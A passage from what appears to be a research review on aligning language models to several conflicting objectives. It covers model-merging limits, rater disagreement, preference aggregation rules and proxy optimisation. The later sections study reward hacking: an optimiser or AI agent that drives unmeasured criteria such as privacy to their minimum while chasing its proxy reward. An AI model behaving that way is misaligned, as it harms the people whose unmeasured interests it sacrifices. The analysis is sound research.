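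The variance formula also holds for distributions that aren't normal, but the step from variance to performance is weak. If the experts are uncorrelated, the variance of their average tends to zero as more are merged. Since the mean change is also zero, the merged model returns to its starting point and loses everything its experts learned, yet the theorem equates this fall in variance with the benefit of merging.

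The paper's second argument concerns the width of the region of good parameters, which it puts at roughly

√(2ε · Σ 1/λᵢ)

where ε is the tolerated loss and λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in the direction that expert i adds. It infers that each expert contributes less than the one before because a square root flattens as its argument grows. That is true if the terms are equal. The paper also suggests, however, that later experts add directions with lower curvature, which makes 1/λᵢ larger. With curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the widths are in the proportions 1, 3.3 and 10.5, so the contributions increase.

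To raise the limit, the researchers amplify the merged parameters with a function that they say makes extreme values more common. But the function raises large values to a power between 0 and 1, which makes extreme values less common. With a power of 0.5, for example, 4 becomes 2 and 100 becomes 10. The method outperformed GENOME on several benchmarks with larger numbers of experts, but this theory cannot explain why.

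### Larger merges that keep improving

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) reach a milder conclusion in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, the largest study of the question, which evaluated 10,866 merged models. They trained nine experts (five in branches of maths, three in sciences and one in code) from each of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each number of experts, they averaged the results over all possible subsets of that size, or over a random sample when there were too many to test, to separate the effect of the number of experts from the effect of choosing particular ones.

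Their measure is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to held-out text. Under all four merging methods they tried, its average followed the formula

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, A sets how much merging can gain, and b is a small correction. The theory behind it uses the same shrinking variance as the argument for an upper limit. If the experts' changes scatter around a shared mean, averaging k of them divides the variance by k, and the curvature of the loss turns this reduction into an improvement proportional to 1/k. Here the variance does have a link to performance, and there are diminishing returns but no maximum.

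Five experts achieved 85% of the improvement that nine achieved, and six achieved 90%. These percentages partly reflect the size of the pool. If the loss fell in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of experts, five experts would achieve 90% of the improvement between one and nine, regardless of the experts' subjects.

A further test with sixteen experts on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows a longer tail:

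| Experts merged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.705 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.651 | 0.644 |

Going from two experts to six produces only 54% of the fall seen between two and sixteen. Fitting the formula to these averages (a calculation not in the paper) gives b of about 5 and a floor of about 0.57, so merging more than sixteen experts might help.

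Some of this improvement comes from better coverage. A merge of two randomly chosen experts has a one-in-eight chance of including the expert for a given subject, while a merge of sixteen always includes it. Code did not follow the average trend throughout: its loss was lowest with twelve experts, at 0.485, and rose slightly to 0.491 with sixteen.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* also found gains beyond six models. In one case, the gain grew steadily from four merged models onward, reaching 1.72 points with twelve. For Llama-8B, merging never beat the best single fine-tuned model, but the shortfall shrank from 1.76 points with two models to 0.58 with twelve. Each figure for twelve models comes from a single merge, because only one combination includes them all. *MIN-Merging* (2025) describes its method as promising for hundreds or even thousands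 of models, but tests it on no more than ten.

The point at which merging saturates may also depend on how long the experts train. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image-classification experts reached 88.4% accuracy on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but merging the less-trained experts gave models about 3% more accurate under three common methods. For language tasks, experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same interval, while the accuracy of every merging method fell by at least 2.4%. This fits Li and colleagues' prediction that merged models improve and then get worse as their experts train longer. A limit measured with heavily trained experts may be too low for less-trained ones.

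### A safety expert in a growing merge

Average loss can improve while a merge loses the behaviour that one expert was meant to supply. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this more directly than their scaling law does, by merging five experts for maths, code, multilingual understanding, safety and instruction-following. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean score across all benchmarks rose from 0.411 for single experts to 0.469 for the five-way merge. Individual skills fared very differently:

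| Policy | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert for that test | 0.835 | 0.545 | 0.816 |
| Mean of the five experts' scores | 0.369 | 0.251 | 0.476 |
| Merge of all five | 0.679 | 0.251 | 0.428 |

On one set of harmful requests, the safety expert refused 81.6% but the five-way merge refused only 42.8%. This is below the mean of the five experts' refusal rates, so choosing an expert at random for each request would have produced more refusals. The hypothesis behind rewarded soups is that a merged model never scores below its experts' mean. This result is not an exact test of that hypothesis, because the merging method, task arithmetic, can also rescale the averaged weight changes. On a second set, the merge refused 61.4%, above the experts' mean of 54.9%.

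The choice of experts mattered more here than the number merged. A four-way merge without the expert that scored best on maths refused 74.4% of harmful requests, and adding that expert lowered the rate to 42.8%. Dilution isn't the main reason for the drop, although each expert has only a fifth of the influence in a five-way merge. Merging the safety expert with the maths expert alone gave a refusal rate of 54.1%, which was still worse than the four-way merge without the maths expert.

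The starting model mattered too. On Llama-3.2-3B, refusals fell from 89.1% for the safety expert to 35.6% for the five-way merge. On Gemma-2-2B, the five-way merge refused 87.2%, and every merge of two or more experts refused at least 80%. These experts learned different tasks, not conflicting rewards for the same reply, but the results on the two Llama models suggest that a large merge could also weaken a harmlessness expert's effect.

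### Five rewards at once

Researchers began merging policies for separate preferences in 2023. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, credit the idea to rewarded soups and to *Personalized Soups*, a 2023 paper on personalising language models by merging parameters after training. Their method, HoE, compresses existing single-objective experts into small adapters and merges some of them into adapters for particular mixtures of objectives. It also trains small networks, called routers, that set how much each adapter contributes to a given input. When a user supplies weights for the objectives, HoE activates the adapters and routers with the closest objective weights.

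HoE's tests span 14 objectives, but most balance two or three at a time. In three-objective tests on the *Personalized Soups* data and on HelpSteer2, a set of rated replies, HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. The largest test uses five objectives from *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in which people rated replies on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

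Li, Du and colleagues compared four methods under three choices of weights. The table shows the average of the five scores under equal weights. It also shows how three of the scores changed when the weights on complexity and verbosity rose from 0.2 to 0.33 each and the other three weights fell to 0.11 each.

| Method | Average, equal weights | Change in correctness | Change in complexity | Change in verbosity |
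|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 58.2 | −0.5 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Output mixing | 60.0 | −0.9 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | −8.3 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| HoE | 62.1 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.8 |

HoE scored higher than averaging and output mixing on every objective under all three choices of weights. It also responded least to the weights on complexity and verbosity. Rewards-in-Context responded most to the weight on verbosity, but with a large loss of correctness. The results have no error bars, and HoE's inventors ran the comparison.

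All three choices of weights treat helpfulness, correctness and coherence alike, and do the same for complexity and verbosity, so the experiment has five objectives but varies only the balance between two groups of them. It covers three weightings, whereas a grid with steps of one tenth would contain 1,001.

The objectives also overlap. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that, in the original HelpSteer ratings, helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63), and weakly with complexity (0.24) and verbosity (0.26). In the newer ratings, its correlation with correctness was 0.94, so the two are nearly one objective.

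The pattern of dominance fits this. Across the three choices of weights, one method dominated another in 9 of the 18 comparisons. Independent scores on five objectives would produce about one such case, and independent scores on two would produce about nine. Some of the excess must come from differences in the quality of the methods, so the count is only a rough sign of how few separate objectives there are.

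Complexity and verbosity are odd things to maximise. A low verbosity rating means that a reply is concise, which many users would prefer. A harder test would use five rewards that people want to increase and that often favour different replies.

Most newer work has not increased the number of objectives. Lee and colleagues tested at most three in October 2026. A brief search for experiments with five or more found only one on language models, the HelpSteer comparison, though larger ones may exist. The search found no study that added conflicting rewards one at a time while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

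| Method | Most objectives in a test found | What the test balanced | Test with five or more conflicting rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 5 | HelpSteer ratings; captioning measures | None found |
| Output mixing | 5 | HelpSteer ratings | None found |
| Rewards-in-Context | 5 | HelpSteer ratings | None found |
| HoE | 5 | HelpSteer ratings | None found |
| Retraining for each weighting | 3 | Factuality, relevance and completeness of answers | None found |
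| Bone Soups | 3 | Factuality, relevance and completeness of answers | None found |
| MAESTRO | 3 | Assistant replies | None found |
| COVER | 3 | Accuracy, clarity and conciseness | None found |
| MO-ODPO | 2 | Helpfulness and harmlessness; quality and consistency of summaries | None found |
| Dominance filtering | 20 | Random scores for artificial strings | None found for trained policies |

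## Evidence from people who disagree about the criteria

The experiments on merged and steerable policies use one reward for each objective and vary only its weight. For harmlessness, this means that harm is measured the same way for every user, whatever weight they give it. People who rate replies disagree about how to measure harm as well as about the weights.

### Weights and scores

People can disagree about a reply because they score it differently on the same criterion (a dispute about scores), or because they agree on every score but care about the criteria to different degrees (a dispute about weights).

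*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a dispute about weights with two replies to a question about how to get to campus. One reply names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. If naming two options and mentioning cost have weights of 0.35 each, while choosing one option and being brief have 0.15 each, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin, even though judgements about what each reply contains stay the same.

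Changing the weights on objectives cannot resolve a disagreement about how replies should score on one of them. Suppose two replies are equally helpful, but Ana thinks the first is more harmful and Ben thinks the second is. A single harmlessness reward has to rank one reply above the other, so any positive weight on it favours the same reply for both people, and one of them gets the reply they consider more harmful. A weight of zero only makes the replies tie, so Ana and Ben need separate harmlessness rewards.

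Pan and colleagues measured the effect of disagreement about scores using MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs of replies, both overall and on separate criteria. They applied a rule that picks a reply only if it dominates the other. When the rule used a person's own scores, it contradicted that person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average scores of the other raters, it did so in 28.8%. The gap was similar with the scores of just one other rater (29.4 percentage points on 2,175 comparisons), so averaging was not the cause. The rule makes the same choices under any positive weights, so the extra errors come from the scores.

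Some of these disputes may really be about weights. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes raters who gave lower factuality scores to replies written for a different question, although the mismatch doesn't make the replies less true. The paper suggests that people may form an overall impression first and let it influence every score. Someone who prefers a reply because of how they weight the criteria might therefore score it higher on every criterion.

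### Disagreement in large rating studies

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and then had them talk to 21 language models. In the survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Matching the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This is direct evidence that people disagree about weights, though their survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies.

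Model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four replies, compared with 25% if people picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone, but people wrote their own prompts, so the 45% also reflects differences in topic.

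Safety ratings provide better evidence of disputes about scores, because everyone answers the same questions about the same text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) analyses ratings from 104 people in the United States who all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe for that rater. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

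The majority of raters disagreed with a trust-and-safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert saw a safety problem and the majority did not, while in 4% the majority saw one and the expert did not. Random mistakes would be unlikely to run so heavily in one direction, so the expert was probably applying a stricter standard. People in these conversations had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply, and disagreement may be rarer in ordinary use.

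For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm, such as a question about which objects are most often documented in the academic literature on self-harm. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and people who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Li, Mire and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, knowing someone's group does little to help predict how they will rate a particular prompt.

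Survey answers can still differ clearly between countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the answers of 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified the right country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with the weak effects in *PluriHarms*, because a classifier can identify a country by combining many small differences, even if none of them predicts a single answer well.

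People within the same country also disagree widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values, such as secular and traditional ones. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their replies leaned secular and towards individual self-expression. By the researchers' measure, that leaning matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

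This uniformity limits what a model can learn from people's choices. If someone who is grieving would like a religious reply but all four candidates are secular, their choice can't show that preference. Sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

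### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

Developers commonly pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model on them, without including who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the standard reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of voters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

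Suppose raters compare three replies:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | X | Y | Z |
| 40% | Y | Z | X |

X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 60%, so its average is 60%. Y beats X in 40% but beats Z every time, so its average is 70%. Z averages 20%. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Fitting the standard model to these numbers gives rewards that imply Y beats X 58% of the time.

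The outcome depends on Z, which nobody ranks first. If raters had compared only X and Y, X would have won. The choice of candidate replies can therefore change which group gets what it wants, even if nobody's preferences change.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If more than a third of X's supporters claimed to prefer Z to Y, X would win. Still, Y is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank X last.

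Pooling can also harm a minority that has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons.

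More comparisons would not solve the problem, because each one records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. Standard training recovers it if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every reply. They also warn that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it might cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

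The hidden context can also be the criterion raters used. One reward model was trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. It scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to predict a range of rewards for each reply and penalised replies with a wide range. In one version, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The method can detect that raters or criteria conflict over a reply, but it doesn't determine which should take priority.

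### Arguments over how to combine people's preferences

A developer who records each rater's identity still needs a rule for combining the raters' preferences. The best-known argument for adding those preferences up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises: each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, society should do the same, and society should be indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is.

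The third premise means that the social value W of a prospect depends only on people's expected utilities u₁, …, u_n. Both W and these utilities are averages over the possible outcomes, so the relationship between them has to be linear:

W = w₁u₁ + … + w_n u_n + constant

If society must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights can be positive. These weights apply to people, whereas those in earlier sections applied to objectives. The theorem therefore doesn't justify adding helpfulness and harmlessness scores together, unless each person's utility is such a sum.

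Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society should maximise expected utility. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. With equal weights, the total expected utility is 1 whether the kidney goes to the first patient, goes to the second or is allocated by a coin toss. Yet tossing a coin seems fairer. Defenders of the theorem reply that one patient goes without the kidney in every case, and that if people also mind being denied a fair chance, their utilities should include that.

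Amartya Sen questioned whether the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure what matters. A person's choices between gambles reveal a utility scale with arbitrary units, and that scale may not measure how well off the person is. The theorem implies that utilities should be added in a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights, and doubling one person's utility numbers has the same effect as doubling their weight. Harsanyi's supporters can answer that any rule that lets one person's gain justify another's loss has to compare the two people somehow.

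The theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. Suppose one person wants more people to get vaccinated and expects a chatbot's reply to encourage them, while another wants fewer to get vaccinated and expects the same reply to discourage them. Both favour the reply, but at least one is wrong about its effects, so their agreement is a poor reason to give it. Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Disputes about scores often have a similar source, because people who disagree about whether a reply is harmful may disagree about its effects. Society could use the best estimates of the probabilities, but someone would have to decide whose estimates are best.

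*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) rejects the sum in favour of protecting the worst-off group. The method learns a separate reward r_u for each group u and trains the policy to maximise

min_u E[r_u] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the average reward of the worst-served group, minus the usual penalty. Suppose policy P gives 80% of people a reward of 9 and the other 20% a reward of 2, while policy Q gives them 6 and 5. The average over people favours P, by 7.6 to 5.8. The max-min rule favours Q, because its worst-off group gets 5 instead of 2.

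A simulation by Kirk and colleagues suggests why averages may be a poor guide. They drew groups of 100 US participants, let each group choose a language model for everyone, and measured how satisfied other people were with it. All-white groups appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but non-white people were worse off under the all-white groups' choices.

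The max-min rule has its own drawbacks. A policy that gave everyone 2.1 would beat P, even though the majority would lose 6.9 points and the minority would gain only 0.1. A group that scores everything harshly could determine the result, so groups would have an incentive to exaggerate. The rule also requires comparing the levels of different groups' rewards, but learned rewards have no natural zero. Its supporters can reply that most real choices are less extreme than the example above, and that an average lets a large majority outvote a small minority every time.

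If developers can mix policies, the max-min choice also has the largest weighted sum for some set of weights on the groups. In the example, Q has a larger weighted sum than P whenever the majority's weight is below one half. So the main question in choosing between the two rules is whether a group's weight should depend on its size.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) set out conditions that any method of learning rewards should meet. One is that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the learned reward should rank the preferred reply higher. Another is that the reward should follow the majority's ranking where a consistent one exists. They prove that standard reward learning can break both conditions when the reward has to be a linear function of a reply's features, and they propose voting-based rules that have stronger guarantees.

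Borda count violates the majority condition in the example with X, Y and Z even without that restriction. A supporter of Borda count can answer that the condition ignores how much the minority dislikes X. Voting theorists have long known that no way of combining rankings satisfies every reasonable condition at once, so someone can raise this sort of objection to any rule.

If people differ only about weights, they can reach some verdicts without such a rule. Pan and colleagues propose declaring an option the winner only if it wins under every weighting that the people concerned consider acceptable. For example, if everyone puts between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness, a reply scoring 8 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness beats one scoring 6 on both. Otherwise, the system reports no winner, or someone adds an assumption and states it openly.

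Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, another set of human ratings. Declared limits on the weights settled only 2.5 percentage points more comparisons than dominance did. The new verdicts contradicted people's overall judgements 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for dominance.

Automated raters often fill in the missing weights themselves. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact results for pairs of replies on five pass-or-fail criteria, and told them to withhold a verdict if each reply was better on something. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same reply after the order was reversed, that reply was better on more criteria, so the models were in effect weighting every criterion equally. With reasoning switched on, the tested models broke the rule in 2 of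 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol judged the text of the benchmark's computer-generated replies, with no rule for trade-offs, it did not state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### Giving each group its own objectives

A developer could avoid combining scores by giving each group its own reward for each criterion. With five criteria and four groups, this makes twenty objectives, so many that dominance filtering would remove almost nothing. Each group would also have to rate enough replies to train five reward models.

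Finding out how to balance the objectives also takes longer. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of pairwise questions needed to learn someone's weights grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives. For the same accuracy, this minimum is about four times as high for twenty objectives as for five. A user who cares only about their own group's rewards still has five weights to set, but anyone designing a single policy for all four groups has to set twenty.

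Four groups may also be too few. The DICES researchers planned their sample around four ethnic groups and three age groups. Treating each of the twelve combinations separately would turn five criteria into sixty objectives and leave an average of fewer than nine of the 104 raters in each combination. The weak effects of personal traits in *PluriHarms* suggest that much of the disagreement would remain within these smaller groups.

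The twenty rewards would probably overlap, leaving fewer than twenty distinct objectives, because people agree about many clear cases. In *PluriHarms*, the level of harm that the researchers intended for each prompt correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. But developers would be adding the extra rewards for borderline cases, where the groups are most likely to differ.

Agarwal and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained a separate policy for each country. They used language models to turn survey answers into pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then fine-tuned each policy on its own country's pairs. This reduced the policies' distance from independent measures of national culture by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the replies. They chose the reply more typical of their country's values, not the one they personally preferred,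 so the result does not show that individual users were better served.

### Letting users choose the trade-off

*One Model for All* (2026) objects that standard training commits every user to one average preference chosen by the developer, and proposes a policy that each user can steer. When a reply affects only the person who asked for it, steering removes the need to combine people's preferences, and so the incentive to misreport them. Steering can settle disputes about weights, but it can settle disputes about scores only if users can also choose between rewards.

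The developer usually decides what the objectives mean. A user of the steerable policy built by Lee and colleagues can ask for 80% harmlessness, but the system message defines harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content", and a reward model determines which replies count as harmless. Someone who thinks that refusing to discuss self-harm is more harmful than discussing it cannot express that view by changing the weights. In *DimSteer* (2026), the system proposes the objectives by finding stylistic qualities that users can adjust. This may reveal options users would not have thought of, but it doesn't ensure that the list includes what they care about most.

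Studies of people using such controls are small. *DimSteer* compares sliders with written instructions among 16 people, and *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares on-screen controls with written instructions among 12, all daily users of language models. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), with 14 participants, reports a correlation of 0.44 between participants' stated preferences and how their chatbots were steered. That was better than written instructions alone, and the closest match came from an interface where people set their preference outside the conversation. However, a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

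People may not think in terms of fixed weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about which patients should receive a kidney. Participants often described some features of a patient as more important than others, but ten applied thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weighted sum of the features cannot represent. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

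*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) estimated people's weights from their choices between patients. People tended to answer repeated questions less consistently when the two patients had similar weighted scores, where a small change in the weights can reverse the decision. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people may also weight conflicting criteria differently on different occasions. If so, a setting chosen once may not fit the same person's later requests.

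Developers may also want to limit which policies users can select, but limiting the weights is a poor way to do it. With the earlier imaginary policies, capping the weight on helpfulness at 0.75 would still let a user select A, which scores 0 on harmlessness. A minimum harmlessness score would rule A out, but the developer would then impose one measure of harm on people who dispute it, and would have to justify both the measure and the minimum.

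Limits are most necessary when a reply affects people other than the user. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital compliance lead who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of a contractor's spreadsheet. The user may care most about speed, while the patients care about their privacy and the contractor about a fair account. Only the user sets the weights, and the Pareto front does not reflect the patients' interests unless the developer adds an objective for them.

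Bao and colleagues argue that firm requirements on safety, legality and privacy should apply before any trade-off. When legitimate stakeholders continue to disagree, they suggest preserving several positions, adapting to the context or involving those stakeholders in the decision. They count any group whose welfare or rights the decision materially affects as a legitimate stakeholder. For advice on medicine or computer security, that could include many people who never use the policy and whose ratings no developer has collected.

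## Evidence on criteria that nobody measured

Developers may leave out a criterion, such as patient privacy in the hospital example, because scoring it costs too much or nobody has thought of it.

### Dominance with a missing criterion

Suppose the four imaginary policies also differ in how well they protect privacy, which no reward measures:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Privacy (unmeasured) |
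|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Dominance filtering discarded D, but no other policy dominates it when all three criteria are counted. Someone who weighted the three equally would choose D, since its scores add up to 15 and no other policy's total exceeds 11.

Adding a criterion can restore discarded policies in this way, but unless there are ties it can't remove any that survived. Suppose π is undominated on K measured objectives, and π′ dominates it once a further criterion is added. Then π′ is at least as good as π on each of the K objectives. It can't be better on any of them, because it would then have dominated π from the start. So π′ ties with π on all K objectives.

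A surviving policy therefore stays undominated even if it has the lowest possible score on the missing criterion. Having the largest weighted sum doesn't guarantee a minimum score on that criterion either, because leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

The harm depends on how the missing criterion relates to the measured ones. If privacy and the two measured objectives are all independent, about 5 of 100 candidates survive the Pareto filter, and the most private candidate has only a 5% chance of being among them. On average, the survivors are no worse on privacy than the original pool, but they would be worse if privacy tended to fall as the measured scores rose.

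The covariance law from the experiments on interference also applies to unmeasured criteria, but a criterion such as privacy has no reward of its own in the combined score to raise it. If privacy and every reward have a variance of 1, and privacy has a correlation of −0.1 with each measured objective, its covariance with the average of their rewards is −0.1. A small training step therefore lowers privacy by the same amount whether there are two objectives or twenty. Adding objectives protects privacy only if the new ones tend to rise with it.

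### Criteria that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an optimiser pursues an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. The optimiser's objective, called the proxy, depends on only some of these attributes. The optimiser changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, it rises without end.

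If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content, whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the attributes. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented values), for a total of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the total can rise to 20 as all four attributes reach 5. But the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

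In this example, measuring more attributes raises the final total, from 10 with one attribute in the proxy to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Any attribute left out ends at zero, however many others the proxy includes.

The main theorem covers larger losses. It requires that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This typically happens because of diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less value, while the cuts to other attributes reduce it by more.

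Fine-tuning does not fully meet these assumptions. A KL penalty stops training well before the reward reaches its maximum, whereas in the theorem, optimisation can run indefinitely. A weak starting model may also be able to improve on every criterion at once before the constraint binds.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the assumption of unlimited optimisation with an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. The agent is guided partly by what its developers value and partly by what they measure. Wang and Huang prove that it never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and usually puts in less.

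The paper's model implies that each new measurement takes effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. The following example illustrates this with numbers that are not from the paper. It has ten equally important dimensions, each with quality equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. True values and measurements have equal influence, and the measurements weight each covered dimension correctly. Ideally, each dimension would get 10% of the effort. Each unmeasured dimension gets 7.7% when one dimension is measured, 4% when five are, and 2.7% when nine are.

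Wang and Huang describe the distortion as inevitable, but their model also assumes that effort on one dimension never improves another. Real criteria often overlap, so a policy that learns to check its sources may become fairer as well as more accurate, even if it is rewarded only for accuracy.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the optimiser keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. They concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

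Their other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This can still fail, because between updates the optimiser could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy. They therefore assume that the optimiser never wastes resources. The person then includes in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and changes them as the balance shifts. In the content example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping.

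Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. At each update, the proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the optimiser holds the rest fixed. But the person must know how much each attribute is worth at that moment, including the omitted ones. The remedies therefore suit criteria that someone can observe but can't easily turn into a reward, and offer little help with a criterion that nobody has thought of.

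### Captions scored on held-out measures

Rame and colleagues averaged two image-captioning experts in varying proportions, one trained on BLEU1 and the other on ROUGE, and scored the merged policies on standard measures that neither expert was trained on. Apart from some noise, the merged policies consistently did better than both experts. For BLEU2, which counts matching pairs of words, the best mixtures consisted mostly of the BLEU1 expert, which was trained on matching single words.

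This is encouraging because the lemma behind rewarded soups covers only preferences that are a weighted sum of the trained rewards, and these measures are not such sums. But they all score captions by their overlap with the same human captions, so a caption that scores higher on two of them will probably score higher on a third. None of them would detect a caption that reveals someone's identity, unless the human captions happened to avoid this.

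An average of two experts can beat both of them and still be worse than the starting model, if training made both experts worse. For example, if each expert lost 4 points of privacy in training, an average that lost 3 would still beat both. When Rame and colleagues averaged five captioning experts, the result improved on the starting model on every measure except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained to maximise.

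### Dozens of criteria in one reward

Training on rubrics is a harder test of whether measuring more criteria protects the unmeasured ones. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of its verdicts.

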